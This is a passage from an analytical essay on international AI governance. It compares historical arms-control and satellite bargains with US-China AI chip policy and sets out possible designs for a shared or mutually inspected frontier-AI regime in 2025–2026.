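*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how AI researchers use nuclear history, cites work that attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to Soviet fears that it would cement the American advantage. One of the reviewed studies concludes that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. But a fairer plan might have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, and Soviet spies had already obtained a great deal of information from the Manhattan Project.

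The Soviet Union lost less by refusing to join the satellite consortium Intelsat. As a newcomer, it would have had only a small minority of the votes. It also did not need American rockets. It launched its first working Molniya communications satellite in April 1965, the same month as Intelsat's first. In 1968 it proposed a competing organisation, Intersputnik, and in 1971 it founded it with eight allies. Each member had one vote, which sounded much fairer than Intelsat's terms, although the members relied on Soviet satellites.

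China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, after years of condemning it as discriminatory. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so it could keep its weapons. It went on testing them until 1996. China gave up the freedom to help other countries get the bomb, and gained diplomatic standing while it was still isolated after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

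| Offer | What the rival would give up | Its position inside | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Its bomb programme, while the United States still had bombs | Usually outvoted, with no veto over punishment | Refused |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Very little, since it could keep its own satellites | A small minority vote | Refused, and founded a competitor |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | The freedom to spread nuclear weapons | The same status as the United States | Joined |

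Status seems to have mattered in all three cases. The Soviet Union refused to join even Intelsat, which would have required almost no sacrifice. China had called a treaty unfair but accepted it once it could join on the privileged side. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of status from that of other changes, including the end of the Cold War, but they give little support to the idea that a great power will accept a junior position in return for benefits. They also suggest that a rival finds it easier to join after it has caught up, which would be late for a regime meant to limit the number of developers.

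### The chips that China kept out

Since 2025 the United States has offered China a valuable AI input without asking for restraint in return. China's response is some of the best available evidence of how it weighs access against dependence.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within American export limits. Washington stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a back door, citing proposals in the US Congress to fit exported chips with location tracking. Nvidia denied that it did, but in August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had meanwhile said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

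In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. Washington had approved ten customers by May 2026, but in July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training chips and thought Beijing still aimed for self-sufficiency. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips Washington allowed each company to buy, thought to be up to 100,000 per company, had to stay outside the mainland.

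By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 trains models about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile had more than two and a half times the computing power of all of China's known AI clusters as of October 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, in about 48 days.

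Chinese companies wanted the chips badly. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was being offered on the mainland for more than 6 million yuan, three times its price a year earlier. AsiaOne also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. So the reluctance came from the government, which was willing to impose heavy costs on its own developers for the sake of independence. Part of the motive may be ordinary industrial policy, since keeping Nvidia chips in Hong Kong leaves more of the mainland market to Huawei.

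Of all the inducements in the drafts, assured access to American models may be the one that China would value least. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should give priority to Chinese processors for running models. China was therefore prepared to depend on American hardware for a while to build its own models, but wanted everyday services to run on Chinese chips. If it accepted assured access instead, it would stop training frontier models and rely on a foreign supplier for the services it most wants to protect.

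The H20 affair also raises doubts about safeguards built into chips. Location checks and licences that a supplier can refuse to renew would help a regime enforce its rules, but China's regulator treated even the suggestion of them as a security threat.

### Shortage and dependence

A shortage of chips lowers China's chance of reaching the frontier alone, which should make an offer to join more attractive. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 made the shortage worse by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres, including those abroad, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia had already told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, as Udinmwen reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026).

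The participation condition shows why such pressure may not bring China closer to joining. In the earlier invented example, a rival with a 50 percent chance of reaching the frontier needed to be 90 percent sure that the regime would keep its promise. Suppose that chip restrictions reduce its chance of success to 30 percent and that the other numbers stay the same. Staying out is then worth 27 instead of 45 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 − 10), and the lowest acceptable q falls to (27 + 5 + 40) ÷ (60 + 40), or 72 percent. But the restrictions also give the rival evidence about how the supplier behaves. If its trust in the regime falls from 80 to 60 percent as a result, it refuses both before and after the restrictions.

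To benefit from the shortage, the regime would have to make staying out less attractive to China without reducing China's trust in it. Announcing fixed conditions for lifting the restrictions might help, since China could then see the restrictions as part of a bargain. So far, Washington has instead changed its policy repeatedly, banning the H20, allowing it, allowing the H200 and then restricting rented chips within 20 months. The last change came as Trump was about to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs as one of several threats to the US-China détente.

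Huawei's small output makes China's position weak now, but Chinese leaders may expect it to improve, much as Europe in 1964 expected to catch up with American satellites. A government that expects to catch up would rather wait or sign something temporary, while one that fears falling permanently behind has more reason to settle early. Beijing's refusal of hundreds of thousands of useful chips better fits a government that expects to catch up.

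### The organisation China proposes instead

China objects in principle to a closed frontier. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and condemned the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains. A regime that confined frontier training to an American project would break all these principles, though one that China helped lead might be easier to reconcile with them.

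In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China described three tasks for it:

- It would bring together countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and help remove barriers to cooperation.
- It would help developing countries build up their own AI skills and infrastructure.
- It would coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards.

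Xi promoted the organisation again at a summit of Pacific economies that autumn, and called for AI to become a public good for the international community. The proposal did not ask members to stop training frontier models. This is an easy offer for a poor country to accept, especially alongside Chinese open-weight models that cost little to use. The offer is also much vaguer than the American-led drafts, with no guaranteed quantity of chips or money.

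The resemblance to Intersputnik is fairly close. In both cases the rival responded to a club with unequal votes by offering a more equal one. China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was, because its models already have many users abroad, including American companies. If outside states could get similar benefits from China without accepting a training ban, a regime without China would have to offer every member more.

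Some Chinese officials and scholars are open to cooperation on safety. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who teaches at Tsinghua University, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations with the United States were making AI's risks harder to manage. But she also defended open-source development as a way to find and fix problems, and criticised American companies for their secrecy. A regime that kept frontier models inside one project would have to overcome this belief that openness improves safety.

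In September 2026 another former diplomat, Cui Tiankai, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI and should expand their dialogue, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The same week, China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay on slowing AI, in which he called for cooperation with China but also for continued limits on its chips. The ministry said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Together, the statements suggest that Beijing is willing to discuss shared dangers, provided the other side does not use them as a reason to keep China behind.

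### Whether the United States would accept limits

American drafters usually assume that the United States would lead the regime. If another group of countries led it, or if China had an equal say, the United States would have to decide whether to join a regime it did not control, which is the choice it expects China to make.

The United States' public statements in 2026 mostly suggested that it would not join. At the AI summit in India in February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. On 26 September, two days after meeting Xi in Washington, Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reported. Three days later, he said that governing AI together with Xi would make it harder for American companies to beat Chinese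 ones, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed even a domestic moratorium because of the race with China.

Some of this may be bargaining, and American public opinion is more divided. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development. Neither result shows that voters would accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

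Britain has tried to interest Washington in something far milder. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for global AI rules at the UN in September, but Trump rejects the proposal, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). Burnham also announced there that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States. On 30 November he presented the Manchester Compact, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would call for human control of advanced AI, reports of serious incidents and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

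The Compact is so new that Washington's earlier statements don't settle how the United States will respond to it. In September Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" for AI, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*. But in November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A loose promise of human control could be consistent with both statements. Independent checks on American companies might not be, and a binding limit on training almost certainly would not. If the United States declines even the Compact, it seems very unlikely to accept a consolidation regime under foreign leadership.

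The United States has a more mixed record on other treaties. The Senate refused to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, but in 1997 it had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same ban to every member and lets international inspectors visit American sites. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023. This shows that the country can accept equal rules and outside inspection, but it had little military use for chemical weapons by the 1990s, so it might not accept the same terms for a technology it considers decisive.

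Trump refused because the United States was ahead, and that reason would weaken if the lead shrank. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares partly because it fears losing. But China's reasons for joining would weaken at the same time, because its own programme would be doing better. Both governments may prefer a deal only for a short period, if at all.

### The talks of 2026

US and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

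At the Washington summit on 24 September, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

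Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that the two sides had agreed to keep humans "involved" in military decisions. This covers more than the 2024 promise, which applied only to nuclear weapons, but it is weaker because the earlier promise called for human "control". Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

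None of these agreements limits what either country may train, so they matter for consolidation mainly as practice. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the Washington summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

An incident channel also works between states that refuse to join each other's institutions. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add two satellite circuits to their hotline. One ran through Intelsat and the other through the Soviet Molniya system, so neither government had to depend on the other's satellites for emergency messages.

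### Equal founders

The most direct way to avoid the Baruch Plan's unfairness is to make both rivals founders with equal power. Scher and colleagues' draft does this by making the United States and China the only initial members of the executive council. Forethought would instead let China buy into an American-led project later.

Giving the United States and China equal power as founders would leave little for other members. Suppose that major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so a country can block one alone only if it holds more than a third. If the United States and China each hold that much, all the other members together hold less than a third and cannot block anything. Japan and the Netherlands would then lose the influence that might have persuaded them to join. Also requiring the consent of most members could restore some of that influence, but it would slow decisions.

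When the two founders disagree, the outcome depends on the default rule. One option is to stop training until both approve the next model. This is safer, but it lets the country that expects to gain less from the project hold it up and demand concessions. The other option is to continue training until both agree to stop, which lets either country keep a dangerous project running. While the United States leads, the first rule would suit China better, because the leader would lose more from a pause.

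The founders would also have to share secrets with their main military competitor. The United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets even with the allies that had helped it build the atomic bomb.

### Two projects that inspect each other

Each rival could instead keep one supervised project and close down its other frontier developers. Neither would have to rely on the other's models, so losing access to them would do little harm. If each developer had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 23 percent with five developers, 10 percent with two and 5 percent with one. Two projects would provide almost three-quarters of the risk reduction that a single project would. That estimate assumes the projects do not race. In Gan's scenario, two racing companies still had a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, so the projects would need a common limit on speed.

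They would also need inspectors, for which there is a Cold War precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in Utah for 13 years while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expresses "qualified optimism" about verifying a treaty on compute-intensive AI development, with checks built into the chips. It suggests that, with enough preparation, most of the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already overcome. Algorithms and data are harder to track, so this method would not catch a country that made large gains with few chips.

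The preparation would have to include chips that both sides trust. China is unlikely to accept a verification device that an American company designed alone, and the United States would have the same doubts about one from Huawei. The two governments could design the device together and let each side take random samples apart. Americans and Russians worked on similar equipment for checking warheads without revealing how the warheads were designed.

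This arrangement requires less of both governments than a merger, so it is probably the easiest to imagine them signing. It would leave two countries at the frontier indefinitely, and each could resume racing if the agreement failed.

### Limits that apply to both

Two projects still have to agree on what an equal limit is. In October 2025 the known American clusters had almost five times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. A freeze would preserve the American lead, which China would probably see as another Baruch Plan. An equal ceiling at China's level would require no cuts from China but make the United States shut down nearly four-fifths of its chips. A government that cares about its competitor's gains would resist whichever limit favoured the other side.

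A limit on the size of each training run would be less lopsided. If each country had used all its known clusters from that date, the United States could have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 27 days and China in about 125, so both could reach a limit set at that size. The United States would keep a smaller advantage because it would still have more chips for experiments and for serving customers.

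Great powers have sometimes accepted unequal limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of large warships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. In return, both countries promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer with a smaller fleet. The United States accepted equality with Britain even though it could have built a larger fleet. The treaty lasted until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, after nationalists had spent years attacking the ratio as a humiliation. A similar agreement on compute might last several years, which could be long enough to matter if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

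### Promises about security

Japan's bargain worked partly because anyone could see whether a base was being built. Most assurances about AI are harder to check. China could reasonably fear that advanced AI would help the United States find its missile submarines or disable its command systems, threatening its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An American promise not to use AI in these ways would address that fear, but inspectors could not tell from counting chips how the US Navy was using a model.

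Written assurances have a poor reputation. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. A rival asked to close its AI programme would want something more concrete than a promise, such as its own copy of the weights, joint control of the data centres, or a sealed cluster that it could reopen.

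The order of the steps can also reduce the need for trust. Gromyko and Baruch each wanted the other side to make one large concession first. The United States and China could instead seal their chips in 20 matched steps, with inspectors confirming each step before the next began. If one country cheated on a step, the other would have sealed only an extra 5 percent of its own chips, which it could unseal. This works as long as neither side can win the race with the chips it has yet to seal, so the process would have to begin well before either government thought it was close to a decisive breakthrough.
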